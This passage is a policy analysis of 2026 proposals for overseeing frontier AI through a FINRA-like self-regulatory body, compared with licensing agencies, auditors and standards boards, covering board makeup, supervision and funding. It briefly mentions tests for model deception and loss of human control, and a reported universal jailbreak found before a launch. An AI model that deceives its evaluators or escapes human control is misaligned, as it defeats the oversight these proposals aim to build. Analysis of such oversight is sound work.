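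Hassabis published his essay 19 days after Google's paper and asked for more oversight than his employer did. An outside body would examine models before release, not just a company's procedures, and could eventually keep a model off the market. He also added the search for deception, the secret tests and the slowdown, but left out most of Thomas's legal provisions, including the statute, the penalties and the supervisor's final say over rules.

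How much the later proposals drew on Thomas's is partly a guess. *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described the essay as sounding like "the same idea". Thomas's fuller design, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), lists his article, Google's paper, the essay and the Treasury plan in order, as stages of one idea. Google's paper links to his article, so that step is well documented. Hassabis worked for Google and proposed the same structure, but he cited nobody. For Bessent, the only evidence is his conversation with Hassabis and the similarity between the plans.

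### What the endorsements amounted to

AI executives who rarely praise each other praised the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful", according to Kahn, and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". The Information noted that "thoughtful" was the usual word, though Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, used "important". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also endorsed the idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", Axios reported.

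None of these statements, as reported, included a promise to submit a model, pay a share of the costs or obey an order to slow down. Musk committed only to a discussion. Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and that the tests should inform standards and policy. That is much less than Hassabis proposed, since it does not require a company to hold back a model that fails. Altman and Amodei also had their own proposals. Altman's was an international forum, and Amodei's was a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

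The companies were probably sincere about testing, since Google, Microsoft and xAI had all signed agreements that spring to let CAISI test their models. But a developer gives up fairly little by accepting an outside test if it can still release the model whatever the result, and Hassabis's voluntary stage would have allowed that. The Information wrote of the praise that "those accolades won't get us far."

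David Sacks is the clearest example of how little an endorsement could mean. In July, according to Kahn, he said the idea had merit and was better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly. About six weeks later, he told the G20 ministers that AI already faced a thicket of laws. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a person can prefer an industry body to a federal agency and still prefer no new body at all.

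### The essay and the Treasury plan compared

The table compares Hassabis's essay and interview with what Bloomberg and The Information reported about the administration's plan.

| | Hassabis | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public-private partnership or SRO | "Independent regulatory agency" in July, SRO in the August draft order |
| Supervisor | Federal government, no agency named | SEC, according to the July report |
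| Coverage | Models above benchmark thresholds, including foreign and open ones | Companies that produce state-of-the-art models |
| Tests | Cyber, biological and other serious risks, and deception | Not reported |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Who sets standards | Board with a majority of independent experts | Wall Street and AI companies to have a larger joint role |
| Compulsion | Voluntary at first, then a condition of access to the US market | Closer to voluntary review, with no later stage reported |
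| Slowdown | Body could coordinate one | Not reported |
| Start | Ideally before the end of 2026 | Not reported |

Many of the blanks in the right-hand column may only reflect how little the sources told reporters. Two of the differences look real, and one is the choice of the SEC. Thomas had wanted a new agency, Google had listed three departments, and Hassabis hadn't named an agency, so Bessent or his staff probably took the SEC from the FINRA model. The Energy Department would fit Hassabis's plan better, since it runs the National Laboratories he wanted to help with the tests.

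The other difference is the role of the banks, which Hassabis's plan does not mention. He wanted independent experts to outnumber the industry's representatives, while the Treasury plan would have balanced the AI companies with another industry. On FINRA's own board, an independent governor has no material business relationship with a member firm. Bankers are not independent of AI companies in that sense, because banks buy AI models and stood to earn large fees if OpenAI and Anthropic went public.

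## Self-regulatory body, agency or auditors: the rival proposals

Americans proposed several ways to oversee frontier models in 2026, including a FINRA-like body. The proposals took four basic forms, which differ in who writes the rules, who tests the models and who can stop a release.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO | An industry body, with a government agency's approval | The industry body | The industry body, subject to appeal to the agency |
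| Licensing agency | The agency | The agency, or the developer to the agency's specifications | The agency |
| Licensed auditors | The government | Private firms that the government has authorized | The government, or the auditors if a model needs their certificate |
| Independent standards board | A board outside both industry and government | Outside auditors | Nobody directly, though a law or a customer can insist on a clean audit |

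Thomas, Google and Hassabis all started from FINRA, the best-known supervised SRO. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a licensing agency, because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. Licensed auditors already check the security of cloud services for the federal government under the FedRAMP program. Independent boards write the accounting standards for companies' financial reports. Few of the 2026 proposals fit one form exactly.

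### Amodei's aviation model

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had lobbied mainly for transparency laws. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have burdened developers while missing the real risks. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

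Under Amodei's plan, the largest models would have to be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei left open whether the tests would be run by a government agency or by private auditors that the government authorizes and inspects.

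Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would first rely on private evaluators. Every covered developer would have to engage one within six months of the law's passage. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government team could eventually take over the evaluations.

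The framework is more cautious about the power to block. The agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time and access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also listed optional restraints on the agency. One would require it to go to court for any of these remedies, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. With both in place, the agency would be much weaker than the FAA, which can refuse to certify an aircraft on its own judgment. If a competent evaluator with full access wrongly passed a model, officials who recognized the mistake would have no grounds to stop it.

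Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described Amodei's plan as a federal agency that could block releases "from Day 1". His documents are more tentative, and Anthropic wrote that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it later. But the Commerce Department's letter two days later, which no court had reviewed, shows why a developer would want the restraints.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

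OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposed making CAISI a permanent institution with its own legal powers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make the release decision and publish both the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine frontier developers from time to time, but they could not block a release either.

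Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* clause by clause. Khan (2026) wrote that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is "a well-funded government red team" with a duty of disclosure added. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits might discipline a company in most cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She also pointed out that the deadline rule makes the check weakest when CAISI is busiest. A limited extension would fix that without giving CAISI a permanent veto. OpenAI would also be conceding little, since it had already accepted a compulsory evaluation.

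Khan also questioned the need for certified private assessors and suggested considering government testing instead. FedRAMP uses such assessors because the government has too many cloud services to check by itself, but there were only about five frontier developers. Officials could test those developers' models themselves, perhaps sooner, and no developer would be paying its own examiner. Thomas objected to licensed auditors because the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether an auditor's results were valid, so two sets of experts would do the same work. Thomas proposed giving the testing to an SRO instead.

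### The plans in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, chose licensed auditors for the draft bill they released in June. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether frontier developers were meeting transparency requirements, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The auditors would check each company every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Fines that large would make violations expensive, but they would not give regulators the power to stop a release.

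A later House bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion.

In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a stronger bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and by September 14 they had not published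 the bill's text.

Thune called his approach a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). That is a surprising term for a power to keep products off the market, though it might be light in practice if the government rarely used it. He told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him but that some people always talk about the worst case. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers in mid-September and noted that Trump still opposed regulation. About a week later, Thune said that Trump was "not really dug in" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

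Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted a new cabinet agency and a pause until it was in place, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). The pause matters as much as the agency because it would give developers a strong reason to want the agency working quickly. Under the other plans, they could keep releasing models while the government prepared, so they would lose nothing from a delay. But new agencies can take years to set up, and an American pause would not bind anyone in China.

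The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government was already deciding in practice which models people may use. Critics of these plans could say it should not make that decision, but a statute would at least have told developers what the test was and where to appeal.

### Gadinis's accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the Treasury, Thune and Sanders plans. He argued that a Supreme Court decision in June let the president dismiss the head of almost any federal agency, so each of these regulators would answer to the White House. He proposed that an independent board write a standard for frontier developers and that a corps of auditors check whether they met it.

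Gadinis thinks the companies have already built most of what such a standard would cover. Major developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let some outsiders test models before release. An internal office at Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party confirms that companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis does not trust internal checks to do this, citing OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive and failed.

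His precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organizations set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London, and they ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. A reform in 2001 replaced it with a board independent of the industry that funded it. Board members worked full-time, cut their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has its own board of the same design.

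This is a good precedent for independence but a poor one for speed. The accountants took 28 years to get from a club to an independent board, and Hassabis wanted his body running within months. Developers could copy the finished design, but an outside power would have to make them give up control, as the SEC did with the accountants. The government is also more involved in accounting than the board's history suggests. Laws require companies to follow the standards, and American auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) lists as an SRO alongside FINRA. A full copy of the accounting system would therefore include a supervised SRO to oversee the auditors.

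Problems found late are also easier to fix in accounting than in AI. A company can correct its accounts after an auditor finds a false figure, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An AI audit would have to come before the release, and a law would have to make developers wait for the result.

### The case for an SRO: speed

The general argument for an SRO over an agency, which Thomas makes most fully, has four premises: AI changes faster than federal agencies can make rules; the people who understand it work for the companies; the government cannot pay enough to hire them; and Congress gives SROs, but not agencies, the freedom to get around these problems. The race between developers, Thomas's starting point, is not a reason to choose one over the other, because a compulsory rule from an agency would bind every competitor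 just as well.

The premise about speed is largely true. Thomas wrote that rules designed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where Amodei reported that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, requirements that matter very little can take up "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy whenever it liked, but a federal agency that changes a binding rule normally has to publish the change, take comments and give its reasons.

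But the steps that cause the delay have a purpose. Khan argues that public comment keeps the industry from gradually capturing its regulator, and that a predictable process lets companies plan. An SRO that skips these steps would act faster but lose some of that protection. It would not always be fast, either. A disputed FINRA rule can spend months at the SEC, and Thomas's instant changes would cover only minor matters such as updated benchmarks.

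An SRO can also lose some of its independence over time. The Cato Institute recounts that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over the securities industry's private regulators. More of their rules and penalties became subject to federal approval or review, and the SEC also used informal pressure to influence them. An AI SRO that followed the same course would face many of the delays it was supposed to avoid.

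Regulators do much of their work without making rules. CAISI, for example, carried out its evaluations without writing a binding rule. A broad duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft, would not need rewriting for each generation of models. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes and formal regulations, but someone other than an industry body could write those tests.

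### Expertise and pay

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, such as what data they used and how they then trained the model. Thomas notes that much of this knowledge is either secret or learned on the job and never written down. Even licensing agencies depend on industry insiders. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, and it drew heavy criticism for this after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

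The companies do not have all the expertise, however. OpenAI wrote that the government has classified intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers that "no private company can replicate". Outsiders can also find serious problems when they get access. According to Gadinis, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of request. A law could compel that access. The auditors in the House draft would not need to belong to an industry body to read a company's records.

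Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, doubts that anyone has the necessary expertise yet. On the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), she said that an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it" at the same time, whereas the science of clinical trials was more or less settled when the FDA started. In fact, the FDA began reviewing new drugs for safety in 1938, about a decade before the first modern randomized trials. This history is more encouraging than her comparison, since it suggests that a regulator can start with crude tests and improve them. But her main point still weakens the case for an SRO, because hiring from developers solves only part of the problem if they have not worked out how to measure the dangers either.

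Pay is a more practical obstacle. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far above any civil service salary. OpenAI suggested hiring rules like those Congress made for its semiconductor program, but Khan replied that such rules speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. She estimated that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. At Thomas's figure, that would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for secure computers or other expenses. A team of that size would still be large for vetting about five developers, so the main difficulty is the limit on individual salaries.

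A government does not need to match every offer, because some people will accept less pay for the sake of the work. Britain's institute is evidence that a state can recruit enough of them to test frontier models. It is less clear whether the United States could, especially after the administration dismissed CAISI's new head within days of his arrival.

### What Congress would grant

Thomas concedes that an SRO is not strictly necessary. In theory, Congress could let an agency hire outside the civil service pay scale, fund it through charges on the industry, free it from the usual timetable for public comment and put company experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never done this for an agency and has repeatedly done it for SROs, in fields from securities to horse racing.

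Thomas's claim is true of these freedoms together, but not of each one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, is funded by charges on those banks and sets salaries outside the ordinary federal scale. But it does not pay anyone $1 million, and it must take public comment on its rules like other agencies. An agency with half of these freedoms might be good enough, particularly if it only had to oversee a handful of companies.

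Thomas's argument also depends on a prediction about what Congress will pass, which the bills of 2026 do not support. He thought an SRO would attract both sides, because safety advocates would get binding rules and companies would help to write them. But the House draft relied on licensed auditors, and the Senate negotiators relied on a government power to block. The FINRA idea had gained more support in the executive branch than in Congress, which would have to make membership compulsory. In the podcast with Klonick and colleagues, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said she was not surprised that this administration preferred an industry-friendly model to Amodei's federal bureaucracy or Altman's international forum.

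Unlike a licensing agency, an SRO can at least start without a statute. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a scholarly article, predicts that industry self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term. It identifies antitrust law as the central limit, since the members would be competitors agreeing on how to do business. Membership can stay voluntary for decades, as it did in FINRA's history. Congress first authorized associations of brokers in 1938 but did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy.

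Hoefer supports an SRO but would not let it make the final decision on whether a company may release a model. A federal supervisor would approve or rewrite the binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect, and any compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. This arrangement would do less to solve the problems of expertise and pay than it appears to, because the supervisor would need enough specialists of its own to recognize the private body's mistakes.

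## Who would belong, who would govern and who would pay

Most of the plans for a FINRA-like body said little about who would run it or who would fund it. Two articles tried to fill these gaps within two weeks of Bloomberg's report. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the institutional form "was never the hard part" and that details such as funding and access to models would decide whether people trusted the new body. Thomas's more detailed article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, came out a week later, on July 30.

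Thomas thinks the composition of the regulator's board may matter more than any other choice. But Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, said in the podcast with Klonick and colleagues that the board could wait, because it would achieve little until the regulator had secure funding, its own experts and guaranteed access to models.

### Which developers would have to join

Thomas would start with any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, a threshold Google had also suggested. He says only a handful of models on the market had used that much computation. Startups that build such models would also have to join. He wants them to have a vote on the rules, and he argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote.

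Anthropic set the computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, but added a financial test. A developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spent $600 million a year on research and had few customers would have to join Thomas's body but would not be covered by Anthropic's rules. The reverse would be true of a company with $2 billion in AI revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations.

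Leaving out the startup is the more serious gap, since a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has few customers. An advantage of the financial test is that it spares universities and small companies that do one large training run. But Anthropic acknowledged that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, more companies could build one without meeting the financial test.

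Thomas, Google and Anthropic all regard computing power as a rough measure that a test of what models can do might later replace. Google wanted the replacement to measure whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a test is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to apply, because a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, while abilities can be tested only once there is a model. The test also gives a developer that would rather stay out a reason to make its model score badly. A computing threshold could therefore still be useful for triggering the test, even after it stopped determining which developers belonged.

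Thomas would let the federal supervisor, not the members, set and change the threshold, though the industry body could give advice. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to stay below the threshold. He argues that established developers would want to set the threshold to suit themselves, because membership determines both who pays to comply and who votes on the rules. They might favor a low threshold to impose costs on smaller rivals, or a high one to keep the votes among the founders.

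Google was less careful about this. It would have let either the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, or the new body itself write the standard that replaced the computing threshold. If the body wrote it, existing members would have a large say in who else joined. Anthropic's position was closer to Thomas's. It proposed that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year after hearing from industry, academics and civil society.

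### Which agency would supervise it

The supervisor in Thomas's plan would set the membership threshold, approve the industry body's rules and budget, and hear appeals. It would enforce the rules itself when necessary and could punish the body for failing to do its job. It would also write the rules for open-weight models, which the industry body would not control.

Thomas does not count formal independence in any agency's favor. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision on the president's power to dismiss agency heads, he expects politics to influence every possible supervisor. He would look to the private body's board for independence and choose the supervising agency for its expertise and its fit with the work.

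He therefore has doubts about the SEC. It has more experience supervising private regulators than any other agency, but it lacks the technical knowledge and the arrangements for handling secrets needed to evaluate cyber and biological threats. Nguyen and colleagues were less doubtful, writing that a FINRA-inspired body reporting to the SEC "could be a reasonable answer" to a coordination problem.

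The SEC's existing legal authority, which Fortune gave as the reason for choosing it, gives it little advantage over other agencies, because Congress would have to pass a new law to make membership compulsory and could give any agency the same authority in that law. If a developer appealed the body's decision to fail its model on a biological test, the SEC would have to borrow experts to judge whether the test was sound.

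Thomas prefers to build the supervisor around CAISI and suggests splitting it in two. The staff who evaluate models before release and coordinate with other agencies would become the supervisor. It would stay within Commerce but be separate from NIST, which is not a regulator. NIST would keep CAISI's work on standards, its international contacts and its assessments of what foreign adversaries' models can do.

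This would put the supervisor close to the people who know most about testing, but it would divide CAISI, which was already small. The proposed division also looks awkward because the supervisor would set the rules for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, while the people who assess Chinese models would work for NIST. The two would have to cooperate closely, or the supervisor would have to repeat some of NIST's work.

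Another disadvantage of Commerce, which Thomas acknowledges, is that its traditional job is to promote American industry. He replies that any supervisor, wherever it sits in government, will follow the party in power. His reply addresses concerns about politics better than concerns about the department's mission, which lasts from one administration to the next. Developers might have a different objection, since Commerce forced Anthropic to switch off its models in June and would now hear their appeals.

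Thomas is brief about the other candidates:

| Candidate | Thomas's objection | What can be said for it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | No regulatory culture; would treat every question as one about energy | Runs the National Laboratories, which have cleared weapons experts |
| Treasury | Too far from the technology | Its secretary championed the idea, and it knows the banks' cyber risks |
| New independent agency | Hardest to get through Congress; could take years to set up | Could be designed for the job, with no old habits |
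| Federal Trade Commission or Federal Communications Commission | Political baggage and entrenched cultures | Already regulate large technology and telecommunications companies |
| Committee of several agencies | Cumbersome, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council has been | Could combine financial, technical and intelligence expertise |

His objection to Energy seems hasty. The Energy Department could hire lawyers with appeals experience more easily than the SEC could acquire laboratories staffed by people with security clearances. Still, Commerce is probably the best place for a body that has to start soon, because CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has already completed dozens of evaluations.

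Any supervisor would find secrecy difficult. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was a national security asset, whereas an AI regulator would soon produce many. With access to every leading developer's unreleased models, the regulator would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They recommend that a small group of cleared intelligence staff help refine the tests but not write them. They also want the regulator to have rules from the start that specify which findings are public, which are confidential to the developer and which are classified. Without such rules, they expect the classified category to keep growing. An agency that had never handled classified material would struggle with this, which is another argument against making the SEC the supervisor.

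### The board

FINRA's board is the usual model, but sources differ on how many public governors it has. The board page that FINRA had online in August 2026 named 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, for a total of 22, so the public governors outnumbered the industry's by one. Thomas gives the board 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A press release in which FINRA announced four new governors has the same numbers, but it also reserves a seat for the chief executive, which makes 23 seats on what it calls a "22-member" board. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), published in April, allows a board of 22 to 25 and gives any extra seats to public governors.

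FINRA's definition of a public governor rules out current business ties to the industry but not past employment. The public governors FINRA lists include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. An AI body would need a stricter definition, or at least a clearer one, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares. A researcher who left a lab three years ago might know what to ask its executives but still own shares in it.

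Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. He sees them as a defense against both industry capture and a politically motivated supervisor. The staff would draft the rules and run the tests, while the board would approve the rules and settle disputes, so the independent governors would not need to be the Turing Award winners Hassabis had in mind. Thomas wants people who understand AI but whose main skills are judgment and tough oversight. He compares the right candidate to an activist investor, who buys shares in a company to force its managers to change course. The comparison fits the job well, although governors with limited technical knowledge would depend on the staff to tell them when a developer's excuse was nonsense.

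#### Elections for the industry's seats

In April, Thomas proposed a seat for every company. By July, he wanted the members to elect their governors, which would keep the board a workable size and prevent any single firm from pushing for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. He accepted that each founding developer might need its own seat at first for political reasons, with elections starting once membership passed a number set in the statute. If there were five founders, and two or three more independent governors than founders, the board would have 12 or 13 members, fewer than FINRA's.

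FINRA's member firms elect seven of its ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three, with each firm voting only in its own category. The board appoints the other three. A candidate without the nominating committee's support can get on the ballot by collecting petitions. Both candidates for the small-firm seat in July 2026 did so, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). One of them, Jay Gettenberg, was on the board in August.

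Thomas does not propose such categories, but an AI body would probably need something like them. If five developers elected every industry seat by simple majority, any three could agree on candidates and shut out the other two. A reserved seat for smaller developers would prevent this and protect the startups that Thomas wants to include.

#### How an independent governor would get a seat

Under Thomas's rule, a nominating committee with an independent majority would send candidates to the full board. A candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. FINRA's board, by contrast, appoints public governors from the nominating committee's candidates. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would let three of the five industry governors reject a candidate.

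The supervisor could veto anyone the board chose but would not have to approve each person. Thomas elsewhere lists confirming the board among the supervisor's functions, though, so he may not have settled whether its approval is required. The first independent governors would have to be chosen another way, because there would be no sitting ones to vote. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Those first appointments would be unusually important because the appointees would vote on their successors.

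Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. FINRA's governors serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. The longer terms would only slightly slow an administration that tried to reshape the board with its veto. If terms lasted six years and the same number of seats opened each year, two-thirds of them would still open during one presidential term. A hostile supervisor might also keep vetoing candidates until the seats were empty. A rule like FINRA's, which keeps governors in office until a successor qualifies, would make that tactic less useful.

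#### Doubts about a public majority

Nguyen and colleagues do not trust an outside majority alone to keep the board independent. They warn of "composition drift", in which the outside members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. Kat Duffy said in the podcast with Klonick and colleagues that, for example, a governor from a state that relies on a particular industry cannot speak for the whole public. Her example does not fit FINRA, whose governors are board members and do not represent states. But some of FINRA's public governors are former bankers, which suggests that the general worry is reasonable.

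Their article proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest organizations. Allies would be more likely to accept the body's judgments if they had helped shape them, and a civil-society member might raise matters, such as privacy, that developers and security agencies would not. But the allied seats would be difficult to combine with classified testing. Thomas would exclude foreign companies partly because foreign nationals cannot get the clearances, and allied representatives could face a similar problem. Allies might see little value in a seat without access to the most serious findings.

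FINRA itself was trying to give up its public majority by the end of the year. On November 2 it asked the SEC to approve a board of 13 to 20 members on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public governors would hold 41.7 to 47.4 percent of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. They would keep their majority on the audit committee, and governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. FINRA argued the change would bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. It also said the conflicts behind the present rules, which go back to a 1996 SEC enforcement action, had mostly disappeared when its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market in 2006.

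Whether or not that argument is right about brokers, simply telling an AI body to copy FINRA would be risky. The Exchange Act requires only one outside director, so FINRA's public majority depends on its bylaws and on commitments to the SEC, both of which can change. If Congress wanted an independent majority for the AI body, it would have to write that into the law.

### The staff

Thomas expects that full-time employees who report to the board would become loyal to the body rather than to any one developer. Companies would also lend some of their experts to the committees that draft rules, to keep the body's knowledge current.

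He also proposes that each developer designate safety officers, who would together form a standing committee that could report new dangers directly to the board. He takes this from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which has a similar committee of technical experts from the power industry. The body could also require the officers who sign off on evaluations to hold a license, as actuaries and attorneys do. An officer whose employer wanted to skip a test would then have a personal reason to refuse, and could take the license to another job. Other jobs might be scarce with so few frontier developers, but even a little protection would help an officer who has to tell a chief executive that a launch must be delayed.

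Nguyen and colleagues want to separate the roles more sharply. One group would write the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. A second would build the shared testing tools, and a third, made up of institutions with a public purpose, would evaluate the models. Companies could lend engineers to build the tools, but Duffy said in the podcast that they should not define the specifications. For the evaluations, the article suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

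The two plans' main disagreement about staff is whether company experts should help draft the rules that bind their employers, and both positions have drawbacks. Thomas would let them help. The CFR plan would keep them away from the specifications, though it acknowledges that much of the expertise is now inside the companies. Nguyen complained in the podcast that the labs hire all the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside auditors. A workable arrangement would probably let company experts comment on a draft and explain what is technically possible, but leave the writing to people who do not work for a developer.

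To find those people, the CFR proposal recommends scholarships in return for years of service, which intelligence agencies have used to compete with private employers. It also recommends conflict-of-interest rules to keep people from working briefly as evaluators before taking jobs at labs. Anthropic similarly suggested a waiting period before an evaluator could work for a developer. Such rules can put off good candidates who hope to earn more later, so the body might have to pay well if it adopts them.

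### The money

Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. FINRA, by contrast, charges its members dues. The body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as a percentage of spending on computing, to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit.

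If the body hired 200 engineers, for example, at Thomas's benchmark of about $1 million each, their pay would total about $200 million a year. That is about 20 times the maximum Congress set aside in January to expand CAISI. The estimate excludes computers, secure buildings and all other staff.

Developers could easily afford the engineers' pay. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, had reached $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The $200 million for engineers would be about 1.4 percent of that. If five developers of the same size split it equally, each would pay $40 million, or just under 0.3 percent of its revenue.

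To raise the same $200 million, a levy would have to be 0.2 percent if the providers' customers spent $100 billion a year on computing, and 0.04 percent if they spent $500 billion. These totals are hypothetical, and Thomas did not propose a rate or specify which computing the levy would cover. A levy on all cloud computing would make hospitals and online shops pay for the supervision of frontier models, though few customers would notice rates this low. A levy limited to AI would need a definition that companies could not easily avoid.

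The better reason to choose a levy is that it would limit individual companies' influence over the regulator. If five members paid equal dues, each would supply a fifth of the budget, and the regulator might hesitate to fail a model from a company that could leave and stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and it would also raise money when foreign and open-weight models run on American computers. But it would spread influence less widely than Thomas implies. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Amazon, a major provider of computing power, is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so some of the largest payers would still have a strong interest in the results.

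Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety specifications. They compare developers who pay their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Industry money would instead fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds AI benchmarks. Taken literally, this rule would also exclude Thomas's levy, since developers buy so much computing power that they would end up paying much of the levy. That seems stricter than necessary, because a company that cannot refuse to pay has little leverage. Nguyen and colleagues also don't identify a neutral source of funding. Congress is the obvious one, but its record with CAISI is not encouraging.

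A modest public grant might be enough to pay for writing specifications, which is much cheaper than testing models. Anthropic suggested funding the evaluators with government money or a common industry fund. Either would at least stop a developer from paying its own evaluator directly.

Fines are a bad source of income for a regulator because keeping them gives it a reason to impose more. FINRA (2026) accounts for its fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can use them. An AI body with only a few members would need the same rule even more than FINRA does, since one large fine could cover a year's salaries.

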